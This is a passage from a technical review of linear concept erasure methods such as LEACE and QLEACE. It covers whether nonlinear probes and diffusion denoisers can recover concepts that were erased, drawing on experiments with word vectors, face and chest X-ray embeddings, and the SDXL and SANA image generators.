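The construction proves only that cross-attention can break linear guardedness. Its weights are hand-picked, and a trained layer might never multiply the features that matter for a given concept. Researchers would need to examine or intervene on trained layers to find out whether they multiply those features.

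### Editing every layer

Concept scrubbing erases the concept again at each layer, in case a layer has recreated it. Belrose and colleagues fit a new LEACE edit each time, using vectors that the earlier edits have already altered. Storing every intermediate vector took up to 500 GB in their experiments. Recomputing the vectors instead saves that space, but makes the computation grow with the square of the number of layers.

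The one-pixel denoiser illustrates what scrubbing achieves. At the prompt embedding, LEACE changes nothing. After the ReLU units, the class means differ, and a new LEACE edit has something to remove:

| Prompt (a, b) | Match? | ReLU outputs | After a new LEACE edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | (2, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| (−1, −1) | yes | (0, 2) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | no | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

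The denoiser adds the two ReLU outputs and subtracts 1. After scrubbing, the outputs always add up to 1, so the denoiser predicts 0 for every prompt. Scrubbing therefore stops this denoiser from drawing the concept on request, which editing only the prompt embedding could not do.

The edited outputs still contain the information. The difference between the two is 2 or −2 for matching outfits and 0 for clashing ones, so a denoiser with another nonlinear layer could take the absolute value of the difference and recover Z exactly. Each round of scrubbing makes the concept useless to the next linear operation, so whether scrubbing works depends on what the rest of the network computes.

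Unlike a language model, which makes a single pass through its layers, a diffusion model runs its denoiser again at every step, on a latent that earlier steps have shaped. An eraser fitted in order would therefore have to be fitted step by step as well as layer by layer. Also, if an early step lets a little of the concept into the latent, later steps can amplify it without using the prompt. In the one-pixel generator, the function tanh(x/σ²) turns a slight positive or negative bias in the noisy pixel into a definite +1 or −1.

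### Guidance can restore a weak signal

Suppose an imperfect edit weakens the denoiser's first prediction from ±1 to ±0.1, and the empty prompt gives 0. Guidance multiplies the difference between the two predictions by s, so ±0.1 becomes ±1 again at s = 10, the scale used for Rombach and colleagues' showcase pictures. The guidance formula applies to noise predictions, but for a given noisy pixel these are a linear function of the predicted clean pixel, so the arithmetic is the same.

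The finished image also depends on later steps such as guidance, which multiplies the difference between the denoiser's predictions for the edited prompt and for an empty prompt by a scale s. If those predictions are identical, guidance can't bring the concept back at any scale. But linear guardedness doesn't ensure that they are, because it equalises the average embeddings of two groups of prompts, not the predictions for each prompt. An edit that looks effective at s = 1 may therefore fail at the scales people actually use.

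### The case for linear erasure

None of this shows that trained denoisers use the nonlinear route. Suppose the text encoder supplies a third number that encodes the match, so that X = (a, b, ab). The class means now differ in the third coordinate, so LEACE sets it to zero and leaves a and b alone. Before the edit, a denoiser could draw the right pixel either by copying the third number or by computing |a + b| − 1. Both strategies give zero training loss, and testing on unedited prompts can't reveal which one it learned. After the edit, a denoiser that copied the third number predicts a grey pixel for every prompt, while one that computed |a + b| − 1 draws the same pixels as before.

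Defenders of linear erasure can argue that trained networks mostly copy features that are already stored along directions in their internal vectors. This argument rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as such directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect this, since neural networks apply many affine transformations, which can manipulate these features with little distortion. A unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up a feature stored along a direction immediately, while comparing the signs of two values takes extra units and another step.

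*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) reviews further supporting evidence from image models. In some experiments, linear probes extracted depth and the separation of figure from background long before a diffusion model had finished an image. In others, scaling a single vector at the narrowest part of the U-Net gradually changed attributes of the picture. If denoisers also represent garbage trucks or Van Gogh's brushwork linearly, the two-sign example may not matter in practice.

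Some networks seem to store combinations such as ab along their own directions. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites observations by Marks that language models often have directions for the XOR of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present, as in a clashing outfit. In the toy network that *Compressed Computation* analyses, a linear readout can recover such an XOR, but only with much larger weights than it needs for a basic feature.

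The evidence on how common this is remains mixed. In the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one researcher describes adding "Alice" or "Bob" to Amazon reviews and training linear probes on a model's internal vectors. The probes were over 90% accurate on the name and on the review's sentiment, but at most 75% accurate on the XOR of the two. Another commenter points out that a probe can reach about 75% on an XOR by computing whether either feature is present, even if the model hasn't computed the XOR.

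One explanation in the same discussion is that two features carried by one attention head compete in its softmax, so each comes out slightly different when the other is present. The output 0.5a + 0.4ab in the attention example above is a case of this. LEACE can find and remove ab, but the network still has the a and b it used to compute ab, and a later layer may multiply them again.

### The case against relying on it

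The hypothesis is much weaker as a general law. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which networks represent all their features linearly, from a weak one, in which they represent only some features linearly. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric layers. The weak version is almost impossible to refute because it allows for nonlinear features. A developer also can't use it to determine whether the concept they want to erase is represented linearly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings.

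One experiment in the survey closely resembles the two-sign example. Researchers trained linear probes on a language model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but at the fourth layer they were 99% accurate at telling whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move on black's turn, or to the opponent on white's turn. Colour therefore depends on whether two signs, ownership and turn, match. A linear eraser fitted to the label "black" would have little to remove. Ownership would remain almost perfectly readable, and the network could combine it with turn to work out the colour.

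Butt and colleagues looked for curved representations in FLUX.1, a newer family of image models. They wrote prompts for five degrees of an attribute, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and generated images from the same starting noise. Across a range of attributes, the model's internal vectors for the middle degrees deviated substantially from the line between the two extremes, where they would fall if the attribute lay along one direction. When they moved a vector along that line, the image kept the original attribute for a while and then jumped to the other extreme.

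This affects concepts that come in degrees more than those that are simply present or absent. Butt and colleagues reached both straight and coily hair by steering along a straight line, but they did not test erasure. An eraser fitted only to those two extremes would remove the direction between their means and could leave whatever distinguishes wavy hair in other directions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the related point that, in image encoders, a linear classifier may separate the values of a concept even if no consistent direction leads from one value to another.

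Knowing that a layer stores a feature linearly does not tell us how the next layer uses it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons, with every feature linearly readable. The next layer has far fewer neurons than there are stored features, and each neuron computes only one linear score before its nonlinearity. This suggests that layers do more than extract features one at a time. They might combine features in ways that matter to a concept without isolating the concept itself.

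### What evidence would decide the question

Neither linear nor nonlinear probes can settle whether a denoiser escapes the guarantee. Lee and colleagues distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as one, that a linear function can read a feature from a representation and that the network uses that representation to produce its output. A probe tests the first claim, but testing the second requires changing the representation and observing the output. They add that any such result holds for a particular model, layer, feature and set of inputs, so a finding about sentiment in a language model is little evidence about nudity in Stable Diffusion.

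If a test uses a sufficiently flexible map, the map can learn the task itself, so its success doesn't show that the network had already solved it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) compares linear and nonlinear maps between a network's internal vectors and the variables it might be computing. The nonlinear maps gave near-perfect results throughout training, while the linear maps' results followed the network's actual performance more closely.

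A more informative experiment for an image generator would use pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. Researchers would erase the concept linearly, generate images for both prompts from the same starting noise at normal guidance, and compare how often a detector finds the concept in each set. If the two rates are equal and the images are otherwise intact, the denoiser was probably relying on what the eraser removed. A random edit of the same size would be the control, since badly damaged images would also make the rates equal.

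If the detector still finds the concept more often when the prompt includes it, the denoiser might be reading the concept nonlinearly, or the eraser might not fit these prompts. To separate the two explanations, we would check that the class means are equal on the tested prompts and refit the eraser if they are not. It would also help to add only the removed component to prompts without the concept. If the concept then appears, that component is sufficient for drawing it, although the denoiser might also be able to draw it from other information.

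Such results would apply to a denoiser that stays frozen after the edit. Further training on erased embeddings rewards the denoiser for finding any remaining information about the concept, much as training rewarded the adversarial classifiers of Ravfogel and colleagues. Belrose and colleagues suggest building concept scrubbing into training, but leave open whether the network would evade the scrubbing by encoding the concept completely nonlinearly.

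## What nonlinear probes recover from linearly erased embeddings

For a concept that is either present or absent, LEACE removes one direction from an embedding that typically has hundreds of dimensions. Two embeddings become identical only if they differ along exactly that direction, so almost all embeddings stay distinct, and a flexible enough probe could memorise which of them expressed the concept. In the experiments below, nonlinear probes also learned rules that worked on new inputs, sometimes almost as well as before the erasure.

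### Gender in word vectors

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) studied GloVe vectors for words labelled as male-biased or female-biased. Before erasure, every type of kernel classifier they tried, including a linear one, predicted the label with over 99% accuracy. They then removed one direction using the same kind of linear game as RLACE. A linear classifier's accuracy fell to 54%, which is close to guessing if the two groups are about equally large. But a classifier with a polynomial kernel still reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97%.

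This test of a linear projection is slightly indirect because the researchers gave the classifiers the output of a small neural network they had trained to reproduce the erasure's effect on the original vectors. That network receives only the word vector, so it can't add gender information that the vector lacked, but it may keep some that an exact projection would remove.

The main aim of the work was to extend erasure to nonlinear classifiers. A kernel measures the similarity of two vectors, and its value equals the dot product of two longer vectors computed from them. For an embedding (a, b), the longer vector of a degree-2 polynomial kernel has six features, including a², b² and the product ab. A linear eraser applied to these features can therefore remove the product that revealed matching outfits in the hat-and-scarf example.

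Kernel-based erasure gave some protection against a classifier with the same kernel and settings, whose accuracy averaged 59% for polynomial kernels and 69% for Gaussian ones. But a polynomial classifier with different settings recovered gender with 98% accuracy, and the neural network reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. Combining several kernels didn't help either. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that each kernel and choice of settings defines its own set of features, so a concept that is no longer separable in one set can remain separable in another. Later erasers, such as the one Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham propose in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), aim to make embeddings statistically independent of the concept instead of protecting against one type of classifier.

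### Attributes in face embeddings

The largest test of LEACE against nonlinear probes, by He and colleagues, used photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labeled for attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. They computed embeddings of the photographs with four image encoders, including CLIP's. They fitted LEACE on some people's photographs, trained probes on the erased embeddings of other people's photographs, and tested the probes on a third group's. The nonlinear probe was a neural network with two hidden layers.

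They report AUROC instead of accuracy, so 0.5 takes the place of the majority rate, however common the attribute is. Averaged over 85 pairs of attributes, the results after LEACE were:

| Probe | Tested on | AUROC across the four encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear | new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network | new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The score on the fitting data would be 0.5 for any attribute, so only the results on new people are informative. They show how much a linear probe can recover because of sampling error, and how much more a nonlinear probe can recover.

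He and colleagues measured how well the better of the two probes could detect an attribute, before and after erasure, among photographs that shared a second attribute. After LEACE, the probe scored between 0.860 and 0.900 and kept 91.5–97.3% of its original advantage over chance, which implies that it scored roughly 0.9 before erasure.

### Equal averages can force differences within groups

He and colleagues also prove that equalising averages over a whole population can force the concept to remain linearly detectable within parts of it.

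Suppose that 80% of prompts naming Van Gogh ask for a landscape, but only 20% of other prompts do. A linear "landscape" score that ignored the painter might average 1 for landscapes and 0 for other subjects. It would then average 0.8 over the Van Gogh prompts and 0.2 over the rest, which linear guardedness forbids. If the erased embedding still has a linear landscape score, that score must also depend on the painter. For example, its averages could be:

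| Subject | Van Gogh prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape | 0.4 | 1 |
| Other | −0.6 | 0 |

Now both groups of prompts average 0.2, since 0.8·0.4 + 0.2·(−0.6) = 0.2 and 0.2·1 + 0.8·0 = 0.2. But among landscapes, the score is lower on average when the prompt names Van Gogh. In general, if painter and subject are associated and the average embedding still differs between subjects, the painter remains linearly detectable within at least one subject group. A denoiser receives the subject and the painter in the same prompt, so it could use this difference even though a linear probe on all prompts would not detect it.

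He and colleagues found this pattern in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The concept was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that a patient has had treatment. The authorised task was to diagnose pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. About 39% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a tube, compared with 1% of the others. The embeddings came from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. The probes' AUROC for detecting a tube was:

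| Probe | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Better of linear and nonlinear, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Better of linear and nonlinear, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| Linear, same diagnosis | 0.822 | 0.606 |

The comparison within diagnoses shows that the embeddings still reveal something beyond the diagnosis after erasure. An auditor who looked only at all images together could miss this, because the score after erasure is 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. The evidence is weaker for patients without a collapsed lung, because each test set had only 34 images of such patients with a tube.

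Sampling error explains part of the linear probe's success, but apparently not all of it. When the researchers fitted and tested LEACE on the same embeddings, the linear probe still scored 0.564 among images without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. A variant of LEACE that equalises averages within each diagnosis lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. In the main experiment, where they applied the erasers to new patients, that variant lowered the stronger attacker's score within diagnoses only from 0.771 to 0.767.

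The edit also degraded linear classifiers much more than nonlinear ones. For diagnosing a collapsed lung, a linear classifier's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. A linear edit can thus make information much harder for a linear classifier to use while leaving it almost fully available to a neural network trained on the edited vectors.

### Image classifiers trained on erased pictures

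Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, applied erasure directly to images, treating the pixel values as the embedding and the type of object as the concept. They then trained image classifiers from scratch on the edited images. After LEACE, a linear classifier can no longer learn the object types from the pixels of the images LEACE was fitted to, but a person looking at an edited picture of a ship still sees a ship.

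Their main measure is description length, the area under a curve that plots a classifier's validation loss against the amount of training data. A higher number means slower learning. They don't report accuracy, so their results can't be compared with a majority rate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the description lengths after they had standardised the pixels were:

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | QLEACE |
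|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional network) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 (transformer) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

LEACE slowed learning but didn't stop it. For ConvNeXt, its effect was no larger than the variation between training runs. Widening the networks beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 neurons didn't make the edited pictures easier to learn from.

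The slowdown fits earlier evidence that networks learn simple statistics, such as averages, before more complex ones. This gives some support to linear erasure for image generators, since a denoiser may have come to rely on the difference in averages early in training. But the same evidence suggests that it would have learned other cues later.

QLEACE, the quadratic version, gives every class the same covariance matrix as well as the same mean. The proof extends the one for LEACE, because the average score of a degree-N polynomial predictor depends only on the averages of products of up to N embedding entries. If those averages are the same in every class, Jensen's inequality again implies that no such predictor can beat a constant guess under a convex loss. LEACE covers N = 1 and QLEACE covers N = 2. In the hat-and-scarf example, the product ab averages 1 for matching outfits and −1 for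 clashing ones, so a quadratic eraser would have to change the embeddings that LEACE left unchanged.

QLEACE applies a different transformation to each class, so it needs the label of every picture it edits, and the edit can encode that label in the picture. Suppose a pixel takes the values −1 and 1 equally often in class A. In class B, it is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability. Both averages are 0, but the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. If the classes are equally common, QLEACE gives both a standard deviation of 0.75 by multiplying class A by 0.75 and class B by 1.5. Class A then has the values −0.75 and 0.75, and class B has −1.5, 0 and 1.5. Before the edit, the best possible rule identified the class 87.5% of the time. After it, every value reveals the class, even though no linear or quadratic predictor can beat a constant guess in expected convex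 loss.

The more advanced networks learned to use information of this kind. For about 16 passes through the data, Swin and ConvNeXt learned more slowly after QLEACE than after any other edit. Their loss then dropped sharply and fell below the loss on unedited pictures. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring". They also tried a version that applies the same transformation to every picture, so it cannot add information about the label. This version leaves some of the differences in covariance, and ConvNeXt's description length after it was 4.92, slightly below the figure for unedited pictures.

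He and colleagues saw a similar effect on the chest X-rays with another method that uses each image's label. The method subtracts the overall difference in means between images with and without a tube. Part of that difference is due to the diagnosis, so subtracting all of it can push the two groups further apart within a diagnosis. The neural network's AUROC for detecting a tube within diagnoses rose from 0.877 on unedited embeddings to 0.944 on edited ones.

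Label-dependent erasers would be of little use for prompts, because a system that already had a label for whether a prompt expressed the concept could refuse the prompt instead.

### The untested case of prompt embeddings

No published study appears to have used LEACE or INLP to erase a concept and then trained nonlinear probes on the erased prompt embeddings from CLIP or T5, a text encoder used in some newer image generators. The closest evidence is the CelebA experiment, which used CLIP's image encoder and had one vector per photograph. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, which produces one vector per token.

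The missing experiment, which would train a nonlinear probe on linearly erased prompt embeddings, would be inexpensive. Researchers could fit an eraser on one set of prompts with and without the concept, apply it to a second set, and train a neural network to detect the concept from the full list of erased token vectors. The test prompts would need new wordings, because the network could otherwise succeed by memorising phrases. Since a concept survived linear erasure in both word vectors and image embeddings, prompt embeddings are unlikely to be an exception, but the size of the effect is unknown.

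### What probes can and cannot establish

If a probe predicts the concept label on new inputs better than guessing, by more than chance variation would explain, the erased embedding still contains information about that label. Claim (b), full independence, is then false for that population. The result doesn't identify which features the probe used.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can use features merely correlated with a concept, even when the embedding also contains features that the concept causes and that predict its label perfectly. This happens when the probe is trained to separate the classes by the widest possible margin and the correlated features help to separate the examples closest to the boundary. A probe for Van Gogh might therefore partly detect sunflowers and wheat fields. If it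 still succeeds after erasure, the embedding may retain only information about these subjects, and the generator might paint them in a generic style.

A lower score is just as hard to interpret. If the subject of a prompt alone predicts the painter 80% of the time, a probe could reach 80% accuracy even with every feature specific to the painter gone. But 80% accuracy doesn't show that those features are gone, as Kumar and colleagues point out in their analysis of erasers trained against a probe.

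A probe that performs at chance may still have missed information about the erased concept. Akbari and colleagues tested embeddings from a nonlinear eraser and found that a neural network with two hidden layers performed at chance, while a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel was about 80% accurate. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural network was about as accurate as the support vector machine. The concept was still in the embeddings, but the eraser had made it harder for one type of classifier to find.

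A successful probe also doesn't show that the information affects what a model does. In the GloVe experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues also measured how much more closely male names than female names were associated with scientific rather than artistic fields. Every eraser, including the linear one, lowered this score from 1.56 to around 0.74, although the neural network could still recover gender with 97% accuracy. Linear erasure therefore reduced this measure of gender bias as much as nonlinear erasure did, but the measure uses only similarities between word vectors, and a denoiser's computation is far more complex.

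Amnesic probing, which erases a concept to see whether a model's behaviour changes, can also mislead. Kumar and colleagues tested it on text classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept. In one experiment, the classifiers judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" or "never". Erasing negation should have made no difference. But whenever negation was correlated with contradiction in the data used to fit the eraser, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing, because it also removed features that the task needed. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

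LEACE removes far less than many rounds of INLP, but the direction it removes can also contain correlated content. If Van Gogh's style disappears from a generator's pictures after a linear edit, the edit may have removed the style itself or made the model worse at oil paintings in general. A random edit of the same size wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because it wouldn't target the correlated features. Researchers would also need to check whether the generator can still paint in the style of similar artists.

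## Experiments on image generators after a linear edit

The direct way to test a linear edit is to apply it to an image generator and look for the concept in the generated pictures. Gaintseva and colleagues came closest to this test with LEACE itself. They edited SDXL and SANA at several strengths, including β = 1, where the linear guarantee should apply. At that strength, SANA's pictures from horse prompts matched the word "horse" almost as well as before the edit. At β = 2, where the guarantee does not apply, they matched it about as poorly as pictures of motorcycles do.

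### Horses, chihuahuas and Snoopy

The edit to the cross-attention outputs follows the LEACE formula, with the subtracted part multiplied by β. For comparison, the researchers also tested the simpler subtraction x − β·⟨x, s⟩·s, which does not correct for the data's covariance.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested the edits by putting each concept's name into 80 short templates, which gave prompts such as "a blurry photo of a horse", "graffiti of a horse" and "the origami horse". They generated ten pictures per prompt. To detect the concept, they used the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a caption.

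The table gives the average score for the erased concept, multiplied by 100. The last column shows how well unedited pictures of something else match the same word. For example, SDXL's unedited pictures of motorcycles score 51.8 for "horse".

| Model | Erased concept | Unedited | β = 1 | β = 2 | Unedited pictures of something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | horse | 71.0 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 51.8 (motorcycle) |
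| SANA | horse | 72.1 | 71.1 | 52.0 | 50.9 (motorcycle) |
| SDXL | chihuahua | 75.9 | 55.0 | 47.4 | 42.6 (muffin) |
| SANA | chihuahua | 76.4 | 73.0 | 49.3 | 43.4 (muffin) |
| SDXL | Snoopy | 74.3 | 56.7 | 48.3 | 56.0 (Mickey) |
| SANA | Snoopy | 79.7 | 57.0 | 44.8 | 56.3 (Mickey) |

The paper labels its table of SANA's horse results "SDXL", but the table's unedited scores match those given for SANA elsewhere.

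We can treat the difference between the "unedited" column and the last column as the full effect of asking for the concept. At β = 1, 28% of this effect remains for horses in SDXL and 95% in SANA. The figures are 37% and 90% for chihuahuas, and 4% and 3% for Snoopy.

These percentages depend on the choice of comparison. SDXL's pictures of cows score 54.6 for "horse" and its pictures of legislators score 44.8. The remaining effect for horses in SDXL is 15% if cows replace motorcycles as the comparison, and 47% if legislators do. In SANA it is between 94% and 96% with either, so the horses clearly survived the edit there. SDXL's edited chihuahuas score slightly lower for "chihuahua" than its ordinary pictures of dogs, which score 57.9, so they may be dogs of another breed. SANA's edited chihuahuas still score well above its ordinary dogs, which score 62.0.

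Linear erasure at its nominal strength therefore clearly failed in two of the six cases and nearly succeeded in the two with Snoopy. The linear theory does not predict this difference, since every case used the same formula.

LEACE had an advantage over the simpler subtraction because it changed pictures of cows and pigs less. At β = 2, both edits reduced SDXL's horse score to about 48, but the Fréchet distance between edited and unedited pictures of cows was 33 with LEACE and 80 with the simpler subtraction. For pigs, the distances were 16 and 37. Both edits have the same linear guarantee at β = 1, so the advantage comes from LEACE being designed to make the smallest change.

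### The picture can change while the information stays

At strength β, LEACE multiplies the covariance between the embedding and the label by 1 − β. At β = 2, the covariance keeps its original size but changes sign. Applying this edit a second time would restore the original embeddings exactly, so the edit loses no information. For every linear probe on the original embeddings, there is an equally accurate one on the edited embeddings.

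For SANA's horse pictures, linear guardedness was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to stop the generator from drawing horses. At β = 1, the pictures still look like horses, although linear probes at the edited layers should do no better than guessing. The pictures no longer look like horses at β = 2, where a linear probe could detect the request for a horse as easily as before the edit.

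In SDXL, the horse score falls from 71.0 to 57.1 at β = 1, 49.6 at β = 1.5 and 48.4 at β = 2. The linear guarantee holds only at β = 1, but the score keeps falling at the two larger values.

The reason is probably that a probe is trained on the edited embeddings and a frozen denoiser is not. A new probe can learn that a negative component along the horse direction now indicates a request for a horse. The denoiser still responds to a negative component as it did before the edit, when it indicated something other than a horse. Linear guardedness prevents every possible linear predictor from recovering the concept, which is more than developers need to stop one fixed network from drawing a horse. But it doesn't guarantee that this network will stop, because the network is nonlinear.

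### Swapping horses and motorcycles

Gaintseva and colleagues also used LEACE to swap two concepts. The edit reverses the linear difference between them at β = 2, so at β = 1 it should give horse prompts and motorcycle prompts the same average activation. In SDXL, the scores were:

| β | Horse prompts: "horse" score | Horse prompts: "motorcycle" score | Motorcycle prompts: "horse" score | Motorcycle prompts: "motorcycle" score |
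|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unedited) | 71.0 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 70.7 |
| 1 | 65.0 | 56.5 | 52.7 | 71.2 |
| 1.5 | 52.1 | 68.6 | 57.1 | 67.0 |
| 2 | 51.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 53.3 |

This experiment tests β = 1 more fairly than the erasure results do, because linear guardedness limits only the difference between two groups of inputs. Before the edit, horse prompts scored 19.2 points higher for "horse" than motorcycle prompts did. At β = 1, the difference was 12.3 points, 64% of the original. In SANA, 81% of the original difference remained.

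At β = 2, prompts for horses produced motorcycles, and vice versa. This is good evidence that SDXL relies heavily on a linear direction to choose between the two. When that direction indicated a motorcycle and everything else in the activations indicated a horse, the model drew a motorcycle. At β = 1, the direction no longer favoured either object, and the remaining information was enough for the model to mostly draw the object named in the prompt.

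The swap is a problem for a user who actually wants a motorcycle. The method that gives *MidSteer* its name avoids this by requiring

Cov(f(X), Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂)

where f is the edit, Z₁ is the label for horses and Z₂ is the label for motorcycles. If the two concepts are equally common, horse prompts end up with the average activation that motorcycle prompts had before the edit. At β = 1, this lowered the horse score on horse prompts to 51.2 in SDXL and 55.5 in SANA, while motorcycle prompts continued to produce motorcycles. Replacing chihuahuas with muffins also worked better than erasing them. Replacing Snoopy with Mickey worked less well than erasing Snoopy, at least judging by the Snoopy score.

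Moving a concept's activations to those of a specific alternative, such as from horse to motorcycle, is a linear edit, but it does not aim for linear guardedness. A probe could still distinguish the edited horse prompts from the average prompt, because they now resemble motorcycle prompts. For horses and chihuahuas, this worked better than moving the activations to the overall average, possibly because the average does not correspond to any object, so the denoiser relies on whatever other cues remain.

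### Did the edit at β = 1 meet the theorem's conditions?

Horses still appeared in SANA's images after the edit, but this does not prove that SANA decoded the concept nonlinearly. The experiment wasn't designed to test the LEACE theorem, and several of the theorem's conditions may not have held.

The definition of Z is uncertain because Gaintseva and colleagues do not state which prompts counted as lacking the concept in the image experiments, though they list examples of the questions about horses, motorcycles, dogs and cats that they used for language models. An eraser fitted to horse and motorcycle prompts equalises the averages of those two groups, but horse prompts could still differ linearly from prompts about everything else.

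The guarantee also requires fitting the erasers one layer at a time, in order. Gaintseva and colleagues compute the overall covariance Σ once per model and reuse it for every concept, so it describes the unedited model. An outdated Σ makes the edit larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds because the formula sends c to zero with any invertible whitening matrix. The guarantee does fail if c is outdated, and the paper does not report whether the researchers re-estimated c after editing each layer.

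An edit folded into the model's weights is the same at every denoising step. If the difference between horse and motorcycle activations points in one direction early on and in another later, erasing a single direction cannot remove both differences. The two groups' average activations over all steps may be equal even though the groups differ at each step.

Averaging over image positions can hide differences in the same way. Suppose asking for a horse raises some feature in the middle of the picture and lowers it near the edges. The average over all patches might not change, so LEACE would leave the feature unchanged. Later layers combine information from different positions and could still use the difference.

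Podell and colleagues describe how SDXL's denoiser receives a single summary vector of the prompt in addition to the token vectors in cross-attention. Editing the cross-attention outputs doesn't change that vector, so it remains a further route for prompt information to reach the denoiser.

Gaintseva and colleagues do not report a linear probe on the edited model's activations, which would show whether the class means were equal. Their results show that applying LEACE at β = 1 in this way does not reliably remove the concept from the pictures, but not whether the concept survived through leftover linear differences, nonlinear features or an unedited route.

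The same team's experiments on language models have a similar limitation. They edited the output of every self-attention layer in Llama-2-7B and asked another language model to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly the text concerned horses. The rating was 8.6 before the edit, 8.5 at β = 1, 5.0 at β = 2 and 0.2 at β = 3. At β = 3, the ratings for five unrelated concepts had also fallen, from above 8 to between 3.3 and 4.6, so general damage to the model caused much of the drop in the horse rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, an edit at β = 3 reduced the horse rating to 0.6 and left the other five at 8.3 or higher.

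In these language models, each attention layer adds its output to a vector that bypasses the layer. The edit changes what each layer adds, but the word "horse" can still reach later layers through the bypass. Concept scrubbing edits the whole input to each layer, which may be why it had a larger effect on LLaMA.

### How much the CLIP score can tell us

An average CLIP score does not say how many pictures show the concept. SDXL's average horse score of 57.1 at β = 1 could mean that every picture contains something vaguely like a horse. But if 28% of the pictures were ordinary horses and the rest scored like motorcycles, the average would be almost the same:

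0.28·71.0 + 0.72·51.8 ≈ 57.2

A parent or content moderator would want to know which of these is true, because even a small share of clear failures matters for nudity or violence.

*MidSteer* reports an experiment on replacing violence with peace in SDXL. In the appendix, the average CLIP score for "violence" on prompts that ask for it falls from 61.1 to 52.8 with both the strongest LEACE edit and the strongest *MidSteer* edit. The main text scores the same two edits on a different scale, where violence falls from 99.6 to 28.2 with LEACE and to 6.0 with *MidSteer*. The paper does not explain that scale. If it is the percentage of pictures that a classifier judged violent, the two edits left very different numbers of violent pictures despite having the same average CLIP score.

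A low score can also come from a damaged picture. Gaintseva and colleagues checked that prompts for unrelated objects still worked after erasure. At β = 2, SDXL's scores on motorcycles, cows, pigs, dogs and legislators stayed within one point of the unedited model's. But for the horse prompts they report only the horse score, so readers cannot tell whether the new pictures were good pictures of something else.

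The test prompts were also easy for an eraser, because each one names the concept in a few words. A prompt that describes a horse without using the word would test whether the edit covers the concept itself or only its usual name. Such indirect wording is common for abstract concepts such as violence.

These weaknesses limit how precisely we can interpret SDXL's intermediate scores. They matter less for SANA's horse results at β = 1, where the score fell only from 72.1 to 71.1, so the pictures almost certainly still showed horses.

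### The concept is also in the end of the prompt

Edits to the text pathway have to account for concepts that spread between tokens. The CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion always returns 77 vectors. For "a photo of a horse", these represent one start token, five words and 71 end-of-text tokens that fill the remaining positions. Each vector can depend only on the text up to that point, so the concept can be carried by the vector for "horse" and the 71 after it, but not by the earlier ones. An eraser applied only to the vector for "horse" would edit one of those 72 vectors.

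In *TRCE*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) base an erasure method on this property. They note that the end-of-text vectors carry the meaning of the whole prompt and influence the most prominent parts of the picture. When they set the denoiser's attention to these tokens to zero, the picture's content changed greatly.

This helps explain why earlier methods that edit the keys and values for a concept's name can miss indirect requests. A sexual or violent prompt may contain none of the listed words, but the encoder can combine the words it does contain into an end-of-text vector with the same meaning.

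The first stage of *TRCE* uses the same kind of least-squares fit as Gandikota and colleagues, but applies it to end-of-text vectors:

1. Ask a language model for synonyms of the unwanted concept and for an opposite, such as "a person wearing clothes" for nudity.
2. Put both into the same templates, so that each unwanted prompt has a safe counterpart with similar context.
3. Take the first end-of-text vector of every prompt. The others carry similar information.
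4. Solve for new key and value matrices that give each unwanted vector the output that its safe counterpart used to have, while keeping the outputs for a separate list of prompts close to the old ones.

Chen and colleagues leave the start token and the concept words out of the fit. Editing the start token quickly changes the whole image, and editing the concept words extensively makes the model forget other things.

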